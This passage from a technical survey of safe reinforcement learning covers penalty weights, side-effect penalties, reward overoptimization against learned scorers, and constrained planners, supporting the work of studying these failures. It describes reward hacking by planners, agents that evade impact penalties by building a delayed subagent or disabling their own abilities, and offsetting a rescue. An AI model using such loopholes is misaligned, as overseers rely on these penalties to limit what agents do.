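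The formula can give a higher penalty than necessary, because G is calculated as if every step earned the largest possible reward. For the lane with its trespass at step 100, it gives a threshold of about 700, although any penalty above 2.1 would be enough. The threshold grows exponentially with T, so a short-sighted agent facing a slow failure may need a very large penalty. If there is no limit on how long failure can take, no single λ is guaranteed to be enough.

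The result doesn't extend to rules that allow a small amount of what they limit. In the table, the solution for a budget of 0.02 was to take the fence path on a quarter of trips. Below λ = 1 the fence path always scores higher than the detour, and above it always lower. At exactly 1 both score 0.49, as does every mixture of the two, so the scores give no basis for choosing a quarter. Massiani and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that penalties alone are ill-suited to problems with a nonzero risk allowance.

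Ramirez and colleagues show the same failure without any randomness. They minimize cos(x) between 0 and π/2 while requiring sin(x) to stay below some level between 0 and 1. The correct answer lies between the endpoints, but a penalty coefficient below 1 gives π/2, which breaks the requirement, and one above 1 gives 0, which meets the requirement by more than necessary and maximizes cos(x). If the permitted level were zero, any coefficient above 1 would give the right answer, which is consistent with the theorem about "never".

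λ must also grow without limit when differences in risk can be arbitrarily small. To make the courier give up 0.1 of reward for a reduction in risk of one in 10,000, λ has to exceed 1,000, and for one in a million it has to exceed 100,000. A finite weight can reproduce lexicographic priority only if reward has a ceiling and violations have a minimum size.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) relies on such limits to design an agent that accepts correction and shutdown. The agent's objective is a weighted sum of five terms: deference to the human, keeping the off switch working, truthfulness, low impact and the task. If task reward stays between −B and B, and the smallest impact that counts has size m, the weight on low impact must be more than 2B/m times the weight on the task. If B is 1, that ratio must exceed 20 when m is 0.1 and 2,000 when m is 0.001. Nayebi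 also proves that when the agent learns these terms imperfectly, the chance of a violation in a single decision is at most a constant times the combined error of the planner and the learned objective. Larger weights widen the safety margins but also magnify any error in the terms they multiply.

Agents that always act with some randomness are another exception. Some training methods reward an agent for varying its actions, which in a single decision gives each action a probability proportional to exp(value/temperature). At a temperature of 0.1, the courier choosing between its two original routes crosses 1.8% of the time with λ at 0.5 and about once in 8,000 trips with λ at 1, but it never stops crossing entirely. With λ still at 1, raising the temperature to 1 increases crossing to 29%. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) proves that no finite penalty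 is exact for such agents, though larger penalties come as close as the designer likes. If the deployed program always takes the most probable action, a finite penalty is again enough.

### What very large penalties do to learning

The agent has to learn its values from experience, usually with a neural network, and a huge penalty makes this harder. This is a practical reason not to set λ to a million, even though in theory that would enforce the constraint. Suppose the network's outputs range from −1,000 near the yard to 0.6 elsewhere. An error of only 0.1% of that range is about 1, which is ten times the gap between the courier's routes.

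Massiani and colleagues warn that large penalties can cause poor exploration and numerical problems, and they expect the smallest penalty that is large enough to work best in practice. The table shows one way exploration can suffer. When every route carries some risk, a robot with λ at 60 does best by standing still, so it never learns which roads are safe.

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) write in *CSPO* that penalty methods need carefully tuned and often large penalty factors, without which agents are either overcautious or keep violating the constraints. Methods that adjust λ during training to meet a cost budget have their own problems. Fixed penalties can still work. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark of simulated robots in which penalty methods outperformed an algorithm designed for constrained problems and found useful controllers that satisfied the constraints.

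### Penalties on side effects

Trespass is easy to count with a map. It is much harder to count violations of a rule such as "don't cause needless damage", because nobody can list every kind of damage in advance. Side-effect penalties try to avoid the list by charging the agent for changing the world at all. In the scheme of Krakovna and colleagues, the agent receives

r − β·d(s, s′)

where β is a penalty weight and d measures how far the current state s is from a baseline state s′. Researchers disagree about both the baseline and the measure, and poor choices give the agent reasons to misbehave.

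One candidate for d measures how hard it would be to return to the baseline. But a single irreversible act incurs the maximum penalty, so after breaking one vase the agent faces no further penalty for breaking more. *Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) instead measures how much the agent's ability to earn reward changes under each of a set of auxiliary reward functions. In the small grid worlds of *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), randomly chosen auxiliary rewards were enough to avoid side effects that nobody had specified. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) found in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* that a single random auxiliary reward was enough to avoid many such side effects in larger environments.

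The baseline s′ has caused more trouble. If s′ is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes made by others. In one of Krakovna's test worlds, it takes a dish off a conveyor belt so that a hungry customer can't eat it. An alternative is to let s′ be the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing, but this allows a loophole called *offsetting*. Suppose the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation and is penalized at every step. The agent therefore collects its reward, puts the vase back on the belt and lets it break. This plan is worthwhile only because it avoids penalties several steps after the rescue, and backup carries that benefit to the first decision just as it carries the penalty for a later violation.

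The proposed fix is a *stepwise* baseline, which compares the current state with the one that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The penalty then applies to each change once, when the agent makes it, and the agent gains nothing by undoing the rescue. Because some actions have delayed effects, such as putting a vase on the belt, the method also projects both states forward with the agent idle and compares the outcomes. In the grid-world experiments, AUP with this baseline avoided offsetting and the other two problems. Krakovna and colleagues do not claim to have found every bad incentive.

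*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes another way to avoid the penalty. If a stepwise baseline looks only one turn ahead, an agent can build a second robot and program it to wait two turns before acting freely. Because of the wait, the builder's measured abilities don't change when it switches the robot on. The builder then does nothing, so its action always matches the baseline and it incurs no penalty, whatever the second robot does. Projecting the states forward with the builder idle makes this harder, because the second robot can no longer distinguish the projection from what really happens.

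A penalty based on what an agent *could* do falls when the agent limits its own options, whether or not it builds robots. In the post's example, an agent is penalized for getting close to a button because it could turn and press it. If the agent first disables its own ability to turn, it can walk straight past the button without penalty.

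## What happens when search optimizes a learned score

A penalty weight λ of 0.2 keeps the courier out of the yard only if the evaluator uses the true cost of crossing, which is 1 for every crossing. Suppose the designer instead trains a network to predict the cost of each route. The courier can cross in many ways, through different gates and at different hours. The network correctly predicts a cost of zero for the detour, but its prediction for each crossing has a random error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2. The courier will trespass if the planner finds even one crossing with a predicted cost below 0.5, because that crossing will score higher than the detour, which scores 0.5.

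| Crossings compared | Lowest predicted cost, on average | Score of that crossing | Chance that the robot crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 6% |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 46% |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 99.8% |

The network's estimates for crossings are correct on average, and λ is the same in every row. The robot trespasses because the planner picks the crossing whose error raises its score the most. Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*: the option with the highest estimate tends to be overestimated, even if each estimate is unbiased.

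When N options are about equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the winner's score is too high by about σ√(2 log N) (Jia, Liu and colleagues, *Search or Scoring?*, 2026). This overestimate grows slowly with N, so a larger penalty can postpone the problem. The courier has even odds of crossing once the planner compares about 110 crossings with λ at 0.2, or about 22,000 with λ at 0.5.

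### When a higher score means a worse plan

An error that raises every plan's score by the same amount does no harm, because the ranking is still correct. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-N sampling then can't systematically lower the true reward. Random errors can be fairly harmless too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) consider true values and errors that are independent and normally distributed. Choosing a plan with a higher score then still raises the true value on average, but by less than the score suggests. If the errors vary as much as the true values do, the true value rises by half as much as the score.

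The courier does worse than this because the errors are concentrated on the bad plans. The network's scores are accurate for the detour but noisy for plans that cross the yard, so any overestimate is likely to favor crossing.

The standard curves for overoptimization also come from Gao and colleagues. Human judgments are expensive, so they let one large reward model play the part of the human judge. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimized a language model's answers against a small one, and checked the results with the large one. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and then fell. For best-of-N sampling, the true score followed

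R = d·(α − β·d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized and original distributions of answers. The constant α measures the early gain and β the damage, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with log d in place of the second d. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data from up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. That is a smaller step than it sounds, since d only grows from 2.4 to 3.2.

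Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that for best-of-N and some related methods, the true reward has at most one turning point. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then recover. Their method for finding the best N relies on there being only one turning point and needs a set of answers with both learned and true scores.

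Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound how far best-of-N falls short of a good policy. One part of the bound shrinks as N grows, because more samples are more likely to include a good answer. The other part is proportional to √N·ε, where ε is the reward model's typical error on the original model's answers. If ε is 0.01, this part grows from about 0.1 at 100 samples to about 1 at 10,000, up to a constant factor. They also construct problems in which the loss grows this fast.

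### A limit on the gap between apparent and true gain

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, derive a similar limit for planners that compare many variations on one plan. Each of the N proposals has an error e, its score minus its true value. Without search, every proposal counts equally. A planner changes this by multiplying proposal i's share by some weight w(i), and the distance it moves from the proposals is

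s = √( (1/N) · Σ (w(i) − 1)² )

With no search, s is zero. Spreading all the weight evenly over the best k of N proposals gives s = √(N/k − 1), so picking the single best of 256 gives about 16.

The apparent gain from searching exceeds the true gain by the average of (w(i) − 1) times e(i), with the errors measured from their own mean. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that an average of products like this can't exceed the product of the two spreads. Therefore

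|apparent gain − true gain| ≤ σ_e · s

where σ_e is the standard deviation of the errors across the proposals. An error shared by all of them drops out. The bound can't be improved without further assumptions, because it is exact when the scorer overrates each proposal in proportion to the extra weight it receives.

Suppose the courier compares 100 routes and σ_e is 0.02. The top-scored route looks 0.10 better than average. Choosing it gives an s of almost 10, so the score could overstate the gain by about 0.20, and the route could be about 0.10 worse than average. The ten top-scored routes look 0.08 better on average. Picking one of them at random gives an s of 3 and a possible error of 0.06, so the courier gains at least 0.02 on average.

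The bound of 16 standard deviations is a worst case. If the errors are independent and normal, the best of 256 candidates is overrated by roughly three standard deviations. But a designer who knows only the spread of the errors can't guarantee a lower bound.

Bakshi and Bose also work out which weights give the best guarantee. If σ_e is at least as large as the spread of the scores themselves, no weights guarantee a gain, and the safest choice is not to search. Otherwise the best weights are zero below some cutoff and rise in a straight line above it:

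w(i) = max(0, (score(i) − cutoff) / temperature)

A lower temperature means harder search. The best guarantee comes from choosing the temperature so that temperature × s = σ_e, where s² is the χ² divergence between the planner's weights and equal weights. This is called χ² regularization, after that divergence.

### Robot planners that search against learned rewards

Bakshi and Bose tested the effect on simulated robots. They first trained a policy by imitation, which they call the cloned policy. At each step, their planner takes the cloned policy's plan for the next 20 steps and makes 256 variations by adding random noise. A learned scorer rates each variation. The planner averages the variations with weights proportional to exp(score/temperature) and executes only the first action of that average. A temperature of 3 counts as gentle search and 0.01 as hard search.

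The scorers were small networks trained on pairs of recorded clips, each labeled with the better clip. For two walking robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, the labels came from crowd workers, who agreed with the true ranking on 73% and 64% of pairs, respectively. For a robot arm, most labels came from a simulated teacher that was right 86–88% of the time. The researchers labeled some of the arm's clips themselves without seeing the true rewards. The planner used the real simulator to predict what each plan would do, and a perfect scorer that used the true reward served as a comparison.

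The table gives the true return, with successful runs in parentheses.

| | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 simulated labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 simulated labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, no planner | 412 | 502 | 898 (10/10) | 898 (10/10) | 1,111 (10/10) |
| Perfect scorer, hard search | 980 | 396 | 1,090 (10/10) | 1,090 (10/10) | 1,139 (10/10) |
| Learned scorer, gentle search | 480 | 468 | 707 (18/20) | 851 (20/20) | 950 (20/20) |
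| Learned scorer, hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 (11/20) | 216 (0/20) | 436 (15/20) |

On HalfCheetah, hard search more than doubled the cloned policy's return with a perfect scorer but cut it by more than a third with the learned one. Hopper is less clear, because results were worse under hard search even with the perfect scorer. The robot often fell over later in the run, beyond the 20 steps each plan covered.

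The drawer task with human labels had the worst result. The cloned policy opened the drawer every time, but under hard search the planner never did. The arm pulled at a spot about 10 cm short of the handle. Yet this scorer had the highest accuracy in the study on held-out pairs, at 97%.

A learned score is usually tested for accuracy on recorded clips, but the planner uses it to rank its own proposals, which are all slight variations on one plan. Accuracy on the clips can be almost unrelated to how well the score ranks those proposals. The drawer scorer trained on 500 simulated labels was 88% accurate on held-out pairs, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns of the planner's proposals. For human labels, the problem seems to come from the 55 of 300 pairs that the labeler couldn't tell apart. When the researchers put all 300 pairs in their true order, hard search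 opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they left out those 55 pairs and kept the rest in true order, it never did.

Search helped in one arm task, opening a window. The return rose from 295 without search to between 375 and 392 with hard search, whatever the number of labels. Adding noise to the cloned plan did little harm here, and using the scorer to select good variations could more than offset it.

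The failures also don't depend on this particular planner. Bakshi and Bose tried best-of-N sampling on noisy copies of the cloned policy's next action, with a scorer trained on 500 pairs. Taking a single noisy action gave a return of 755 on the drawer and 878 on the plate, while taking the highest-scoring of 16 gave 530 and 375. With 2,000 pairs, selection beat a single noisy action at every N they tried. A scorer that used camera images did no better than the one that read the simulator's state. It was 87% accurate on held-out pairs, but hard search against it opened the drawer in only 1 of 10 runs.

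Within each task, the true return stayed close to a curve of the form Gao and colleagues found for language models. It rose and then fell for the walkers, while in the drawer and plate tasks, with 500 labels, it fell from the start.

### Bad scores and missed plans

A planner can also fail because its search never reaches a good plan. More search helps with that but can make a scoring problem worse, so it matters which problem the designer has.

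Jia and colleagues found a simple way to tell search failures from scoring failures. They studied planners that use a *world model*, a network that predicts what the camera will see after a series of actions, and that score each plan by how far the predicted image is from an image of the goal. After a failed run, they used the planner's own scorer to score a plan known to work. If that plan ranked above everything the planner had tried, the search was at fault, and if one of the failed plans ranked higher, the scoring was.

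In PushT, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block into position, 29 of 34 failures with one world model and 23 of 28 with another were search failures. In Wall, where an agent must find a door, 19 of 25 failures were search failures. In Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, and RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, every failure was a scoring failure.

The goal distance itself was a good measure in Metaworld. When Jia and colleagues computed it from the image the robot actually reached, a successful run scored better than a failed one 94% of the time. When they computed it from the image the world model predicted, that fell to 54%, barely better than chance. The planner had found plans that the world model wrongly predicted would work.

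With a search four times larger, successes in PushT rose from 62 to 70 out of 96 with one world model and from 68 to 70 with the other. In Metaworld, the larger search found plans with a better predicted score on 108 of 112 tasks, but successes with the first model fell from 45 to 43. With the second model, successes rose from 27 to 34, which could be chance.

The type of failure depends on the model as well as the task. When Jia and colleagues stored one of the PushT models at 4-bit precision, which makes its predictions cruder, 91% of its failures became scoring failures.

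*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares predicted and real error over the course of a single search. The planner guides a four-legged robot through a maze by adjusting its planned actions in small steps, each of which lowers the predicted distance to the goal. Over the first 10 steps, the real error after executing the plan fell from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 steps it was 23.4, although the predicted error had continued to fall. The gap between predicted and real error nearly doubled over the whole search, from 8.6 to 16.7.

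The same world model could still compare plans that hadn't been through a long search. Given eight action sequences from past recordings, it picked the best one 27% of the time, against 12.5% by chance. Given the results of eight long searches, it picked the best one 12% of the time. Each search had found actions that the model overrates, so the scores no longer indicated which plan was better.

The maze planner had search failures too. Three runs on the same 50 tasks solved 72% on average, but 92% of the tasks were solved by at least one run.

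A flaw in a model matters only if the search reaches it. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) tested world models that leave out part of how their environment behaves. One type of planner showed no measurable loss in any of 11 settings, and its imagined plans entered the missing part less often than a second planner's did.

### Remedies and what they achieve

Bakshi and Bose tried several remedies on the same tasks:

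| Remedy | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 simulated labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 simulated labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (hard search) | 262 | 356 | 504 (11/20) | 216 (0/20) | 436 (15/20) |
| Cautious ensemble | 295 | 374 | 801 (10/10) | 261 (1/10) | 406 (8/10) |
| χ² weights | 364 | 303 | 480 (5/10) | 211 (0/10) | 448 (7/10) |
| χ² weights on the mean of five scorers | 485 | 448 | 538 (6/10) | 219 (0/10) | 360 (7/10) |
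| Calibrated temperature | 357 | 539 | 840 (50/50) | 852 (50/50) | 959 (50/50) |

A cautious ensemble trains five scorers and uses their average score minus one standard deviation, so a plan is marked down more when its five scores vary more. This worked well on the drawer with simulated labels, where hard search had moved the arm into a corner that the training data never covered, but it helped little elsewhere. Scorers trained on the same labels share many errors, and the spread of their scores understated the true spread of the error by a factor of up to 2.8.

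**χ² regularization.** At a fixed low temperature, χ² weights helped on HalfCheetah and hardly at all on the arm. Bakshi and Bose found that χ² and exponential weights give about the same true return when the planner moves the same distance from its proposals, so the main benefit of χ² weights is that the planner moves less. For language models, Huang and colleagues prove that a χ² method can keep quality from dropping below a floor, however many samples it draws. In their experiments on mathematics problems, best-of-N lost accuracy at large N, but the χ² method didn't. The designer still has to choose how strongly to regularize.

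The **calibrated temperature** method estimates the scorer's error on the planner's own proposals. The designer takes 100 pairs of these proposals, has someone rank each pair, and counts how often the scorer agrees. The count gives an estimate of σ_e, which sets the temperature through the rule above. If the scorer agrees no more often than chance, the planner doesn't search.

It was the safest remedy and succeeded in every run on the drawer and plate tasks. But it never beat the cloned policy on those tasks, and with human labels it never searched. It also lost some of the benefit on the window task. So most of the protection comes from searching less. Some researchers go further and argue that agents shouldn't optimize evaluations at all.

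Those results used the true reward to rank the 100 calibration pairs, which a real designer couldn't do. When the person who had labeled the training data also ranked these pairs, the planner relied too heavily on the scorer and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. It succeeded in all 10 with the other researcher's rankings, and also with the first person's rankings after a correction for the many pairs they had called ties.

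Bakshi and Bose trained a scorer on 250 pairs, let the planner search against it, and collected 250 more pairs from the resulting runs. With the total held at 500 labels, this raised the return under hard search from 504 to 834. Adding the cautious ensemble raised it to 975, with success in all 10 runs. The cloned policy's return was 898, so the combination made search on the drawer worthwhile as well as safe.

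More labels of the ordinary kind help slowly. On the drawer, gentle search began to pay off at around 1,200 labels. On the plate, 2,000 were not enough, and hard search still cut the return from 977 to 319. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the best achievable gain for language models grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of labeled comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence from the original model. Past the point where K reaches about log M, more optimization brings no further gain and risks overoptimization. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

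Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty to reinforcement learning, which keeps the policy close to the original model, and found that it worked like stopping the training early. The penalty didn't raise the true score reached at a given distance from the original model, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

World-model planners gained more from staying close to good examples. Liu and colleagues trained a network on recorded runs to propose plans, used the world model to choose among them, and allowed only five small adjustments, with a penalty for moving away from the proposal. This solved 89.1% of the maze tasks, against 67.6% for the long search, and used about a twenty-sixth of the computation. In a separate test on one model, success peaked at two adjustments and was lower at ten and twenty. Jia and colleagues got their best result on new Metaworld tasks by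 averaging the 30 most relevant demonstrations, which solved 127 of 168 tasks. Using a world model to choose among the same 30 solved at most 87.

### Learned costs

These experiments all use learned rewards or a learned distance to a goal. None tests whether a planner exploits a learned model of a rule, as the courier does in the opening table. The same mathematics applies, because a rule model's predictions are also numbers with errors, but the experiments don't show how badly planners exploit such models in practice.

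Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) give a reason to expect cost estimates to be more fragile than reward estimates. In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, they point out that a reward estimate is useful as long as it ranks actions correctly, whereas a cost estimate has to be compared with a fixed limit. A scorer that rates every plan 0.3 too high still leads to the same choice, but a cost model that predicts 0.3 too little for every plan lets through plans that exceed the limit.

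Wu and colleagues studied policy training rather than planning. A standard method that learned to minimize a noisy cost estimate greatly underestimated the true cost and often violated its constraint. They replaced the estimate with the average of several cost networks plus a multiple of their standard deviation, which reduced the violations. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) uses the same correction and notes that it leaves the agent fewer policies to choose from. A *safety critic*, a learned network that predicts future cost, could also underestimate cost when a planner uses it to prune a search tree.

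*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) is the closest direct test of a planner. A simulated robot drives to a series of goals among hazards, and a run ends at the first violation. Younger trained a world model on recorded drives, along with a network that predicts the distance to the nearest hazard. The planners ranked every plan predicted to keep a safe distance ahead of every other plan.

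Younger ran two sampling planners with 512 plans per round and again with 65,536. On the first task, the share of runs that ended in a violation rose from 23% to 24% with one planner and from 18% to 26% with the other. On a second task with more hazards, the share hardly changed. Each figure comes from roughly 120 runs, so even the larger increase could be due to chance. Searching 128 times as many plans did not cause anything like the collapse in the drawer task.

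The violations also had a different cause from the courier's. Between 93% and 98% of them came shortly after a plan that the network had marked as unsafe. The planner had found no plan that passed the check and had no fallback, so it carried out the least bad one. Violations within 10 steps of a plan that passed occurred only about once in 2,000 steps. One likely reason is that the network learned from a measured distance to the nearest hazard, which is much more informative than a few hundred human preferences.

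The required safety margin made more difference than the amount of search. On the first task, Younger's own planner had a violation in 57% of runs with no margin and in 7% with a margin of half a meter. On the second, violations fell from 37% to 13% with a margin of 0.1 or 0.2 meters, then rose to 43% at half a meter, where the planner often couldn't find a plan that stayed that far from every hazard.

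## Planning under a cost budget

With a cost budget, the designer sets an acceptable amount of trespassing for the courier robot, and the planner works out how large the penalty for trespassing must be. If the designer sets the penalty directly, they find out only afterwards how often the robot trespasses.

### The constrained problem and its price

Write J(π) for the expected discounted reward of a policy π, C(π) for its expected discounted cost and d for the cost budget. A constrained MDP then asks the planner to

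maximize J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) traces this framework to Eitan Altman's 1999 work and calls it the standard formulation of safe reinforcement learning.

Suppose the courier's budget is 0.2 expected trespasses per trip. If the courier crosses the yard with probability p, its expected number of trespasses is p and its expected value is 0.5 + 0.1p. The best plan within the budget is to cross 20% of the time, for an expected value of 0.52. Always crossing would exceed the budget, so the best plan without randomness is to always go around, for a value of only 0.5.

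For a small problem with a known model, a linear program can find the best plan directly. Its variables are how often the agent takes each action in each state, and both reward and cost are weighted sums of these frequencies. An optimal policy needs to randomize in no more states than there are cost limits, which is why the courier, with one limit, randomizes at only one junction.

Larger problems usually call for the *Lagrangian*, which moves the limit into the objective with a weight λ:

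L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ·(C(π) − d)

For any fixed λ, the best policy maximizes the penalized reward, r − λ·c. The method then looks for the λ that makes the highest achievable L as small as possible. For the courier, L is 0.6 − 0.8λ if it always crosses and 0.5 + 0.2λ if it always goes around. The larger of the two is smallest at λ = 0.1, where both equal 0.52, the value of the best plan within the budget.

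In practice, algorithms find λ by trial, changing it after each attempt:

λ ← max(0, λ + α·(cost − d))

Here α is a step size. Exceeding the budget raises λ, the penalty for a violation, and staying under it lowers λ. With α at 0.05 and λ starting at 0, the courier crosses on its first three trips, which raises λ to 0.12. It then goes around until λ drops below 0.1, crosses again, and from then on crosses on every fifth trip.

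### Why one fixed reward can't replace the budget

In this example λ never converges, and fixing its value wouldn't help. As in the earlier icy-road example, one route scores better than the other at any fixed λ except exactly 0.1, where every mixture of the two scores the same.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that the problem is general. The policies that maximize the penalized reward at the best λ always include the constrained optimum, but they may also include policies that break the limit. In one of the paper's examples, a robot has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much time as possible in a third place between them. It can do this by choosing at random between the two moves available at each step. But fixed rewards for visiting the regions either make some other plan best,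 such as staying in one region forever, or make all plans equally good.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also prove that an agent can meet its limits in the long run, with nearly optimal reward, if it keeps updating λ *while it acts*. The courier's trips work this way, since each trip's plan would be wrong as a permanent policy but the average over trips is right. Their method gives the policy λ as an extra input, which serves as a record of how far the agent has fallen short of its requirements. In a simulation with four regions to monitor, all 100 test runs met every requirement.

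### Tuning λ during the search

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2018) applied this method to tree search in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs*. A POMDP is an MDP in which the agent can't observe the state directly and works with probabilities over possible states. Their planner needs only a simulator and a budget.

For each action, the planner keeps separate running averages of reward, Q_R, and cost, Q_C. Each simulation follows the actions with the highest

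Q_R(a) − λ·Q_C(a) + exploration bonus

The planner then updates λ using the estimated cost of the root action that looks best. When the search ends, it mixes the root actions whose penalized scores are nearly tied to bring the expected cost as close as possible to the budget. If λ is close to 0.1, the courier's two routes are nearly tied, and the mixture with an expected cost of 0.2 crosses 20% of the time.

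The guarantee holds only in the limit of many simulations. Until λ is close to the correct value, the planner uses its simulations on plans that are too cautious or too risky. Lee and colleagues give a formula for an upper bound on λ, but this bound can be far too high. For the courier, the bound is about 167, while the correct value is 0.1.

In the Rocksample test problem, a simulated rover collects valuable rocks from a grid. Checking whether a rock is valuable costs 1, and the budget is 1. The planner's average cost stayed between 0.09 and 0.79 on four grids, the largest with over seven million states, and its reward tended to rise with more simulations. A simpler planner, which discarded every action whose estimated cost exceeded the budget, had an average cost between 12.7 and 16.3. Its early estimates put nearly every action over the budget, and it chose at random when no action was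 left.

In the video game Pong, the researchers assigned a cost to moving the paddle away from the center. With a budget of 50, the planner incurred a cost of 49.95 on average and won by about 21 points to 3. With a budget of 20, it exceeded the budget, with a cost of 25.4, and lost by 20 points to 2.

### Pruning with a safety critic

Tuning λ inside the search takes many simulations, and the cost estimates are only as good as the planner's simulator, which has to be fast and is often inaccurate. *C-MCTS* (Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues, 2023) instead trains a cost predictor beforehand on a slower, more accurate simulator.

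During training, a tree search plans with the reward r − λ·c, and the usual rule adjusts λ between rounds. This produces runs with different levels of caution, many of them close to the cost budget. The researchers use these runs to train the safety critic, a group of networks that predict the future cost of each action. They then prune the search with the critic, collect more runs and retrain the critic, repeating these steps until the planner stays within its budget on the accurate simulator.

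Retraining corrects underestimates of cost better than overestimates. If the critic overestimates an action's cost, the search avoids the action, so the error remains and the planner is too cautious. If the critic underestimates the cost, the search can take the action, and the true cost enters the training data. Bakshi and Bose's second round of labels worked in a similar way, because the planner's own search supplied examples of the errors it exploited. But this approach can correct only errors that the search encounters during training.

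In deployment, the planner has no λ. When it adds a state to the tree, it checks every available action:

1. The critic's networks predict the action's future cost, with mean μ and standard deviation σ.
2. If σ is above a threshold σ_max, the planner ignores the prediction.
3. Otherwise it adds μ, suitably discounted, to the cost already incurred on the path from the root. If the total exceeds the budget, it prunes the action.
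4. It keeps every other action, *including those whose predictions it ignored*.

An action can therefore stay in the tree because the critic predicts a low cost or because the networks' predictions vary too much. Suppose the networks predict an average cost of 0.8 for the courier crossing after dark, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If σ_max is 0.5, the planner uses the prediction and prunes the crossing, since 0.8 is over the budget of 0.2. If σ_max is 0.1, it ignores the prediction and keeps the crossing. The rest of the search scores plans only by reward, so the crossing then keeps its full advantage of 0.1 unless the planner prunes the branch further down.

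Parthasarathy and colleagues found this effect on a Rocksample grid with eight rocks. The average cost exceeded the limit with σ_max at 0.1 but stayed within it at 0.5, with far fewer violations. The lower threshold was the less cautious setting here because it required more agreement, which made the planner discard most of the critic's warnings.

The networks tend to disagree about unfamiliar situations, where a high prediction may be as wrong as a low one. Ignoring these uncertain predictions avoids pruning every such action, which could leave the planner with few options. But it also treats unfamiliar actions as acceptable, whereas Wu and colleagues' correction adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the predicted cost. A larger search will probably reach more unfamiliar situations, so the choice should matter more as the search grows.

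The main Rocksample tests, with σ_max at 0.5, showed no such harm. Reward rose with the number of simulations, and the average cost stayed below the limit. With 1,024 simulations, C-MCTS got a higher reward than Lee and colleagues' planner got with about a million, on all three grids where both had results. The rewards were 13.9 against 13.7 on the smallest grid and 7.1 against 5.3 on the largest. The simulation counts don't include training the critic.

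In another test, the planner's simulator was wrong. An agent had to reach the corner of a grid without entering any unsafe square, and wind along the top sometimes pushed it downward. The planning simulator left out the wind, while the one used to train the critic included a slightly weaker version of it. C-MCTS avoided the windy route and had no violations in 100 runs. Lee and colleagues' planner sometimes took the windy route and incurred violations, even with about a million simulations, because more search can't reveal a wind that the simulator leaves out. The critic also depends on the simulator used to train it. When that simulator greatly overstated the accuracy of the rover's sensor, C-MCTS also exceeded its cost limit in some runs.

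### Keeping the whole trade-off curve

A single λ represents only one rate of exchange between reward and cost. *Threshold UCT* (Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues, 2024) gives every node in the tree a *Pareto curve*, which records the most reward the agent can expect at each level of expected cost. At the courier's junction, the curve is a straight line from an expected reward of 0.5 at zero cost to 0.6 at a cost of 1.

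To choose an action, the planner finds the corner points of the curve on either side of the budget and randomizes between the actions that lead to them. The courier crosses with probability (0.2 − 0)/(1 − 0), or 20%, and the planner doesn't need to find λ. If every option exceeds the budget, it takes the one with the lowest expected cost. During backup, it combines the curves of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by probability, which makes each simulation slower.

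After each real step, the planner also has to update the remaining budget. Suppose the budget is 0.5, and an action leads with equal probability to a place where a cost of 1 is unavoidable or to a place where the agent can choose to spend nothing. The unavoidable cost already adds 0.5 to the expected total, so the agent should spend nothing in the other place. Lee and colleagues discuss an update that would take the outcome into account, but their published algorithm uses one that doesn't. It leaves a budget of 0.5 in both places, so the agent spends 0.5 where it has a choice, and the expected total is 0.75.

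Threshold UCT gives each outcome the amount of the budget that the plan assigned to it, which here is 1 where the cost is unavoidable and 0 elsewhere. Kurečka and colleagues prove that if some plan can meet the budget, enough simulations per decision will keep any overrun in expected cost within whatever margin the designer chooses.

They compared the planners on grids with gold and traps and on a traffic model of Manhattan in which the agent accepts maintenance jobs. In the Avoid task, a trap can add a cost of 1 and end the run. In SoftAvoid, each trap adds a smaller fixed cost and the run continues. The table gives the share of configurations in which the average cost over 300 runs stayed within the budget and, in parentheses, the average number of simulations per decision. "λ tuning" is Lee and colleagues' method.

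| Task | Threshold UCT, shortest search | Threshold UCT, longest search | λ tuning, shortest search | λ tuning, longest search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
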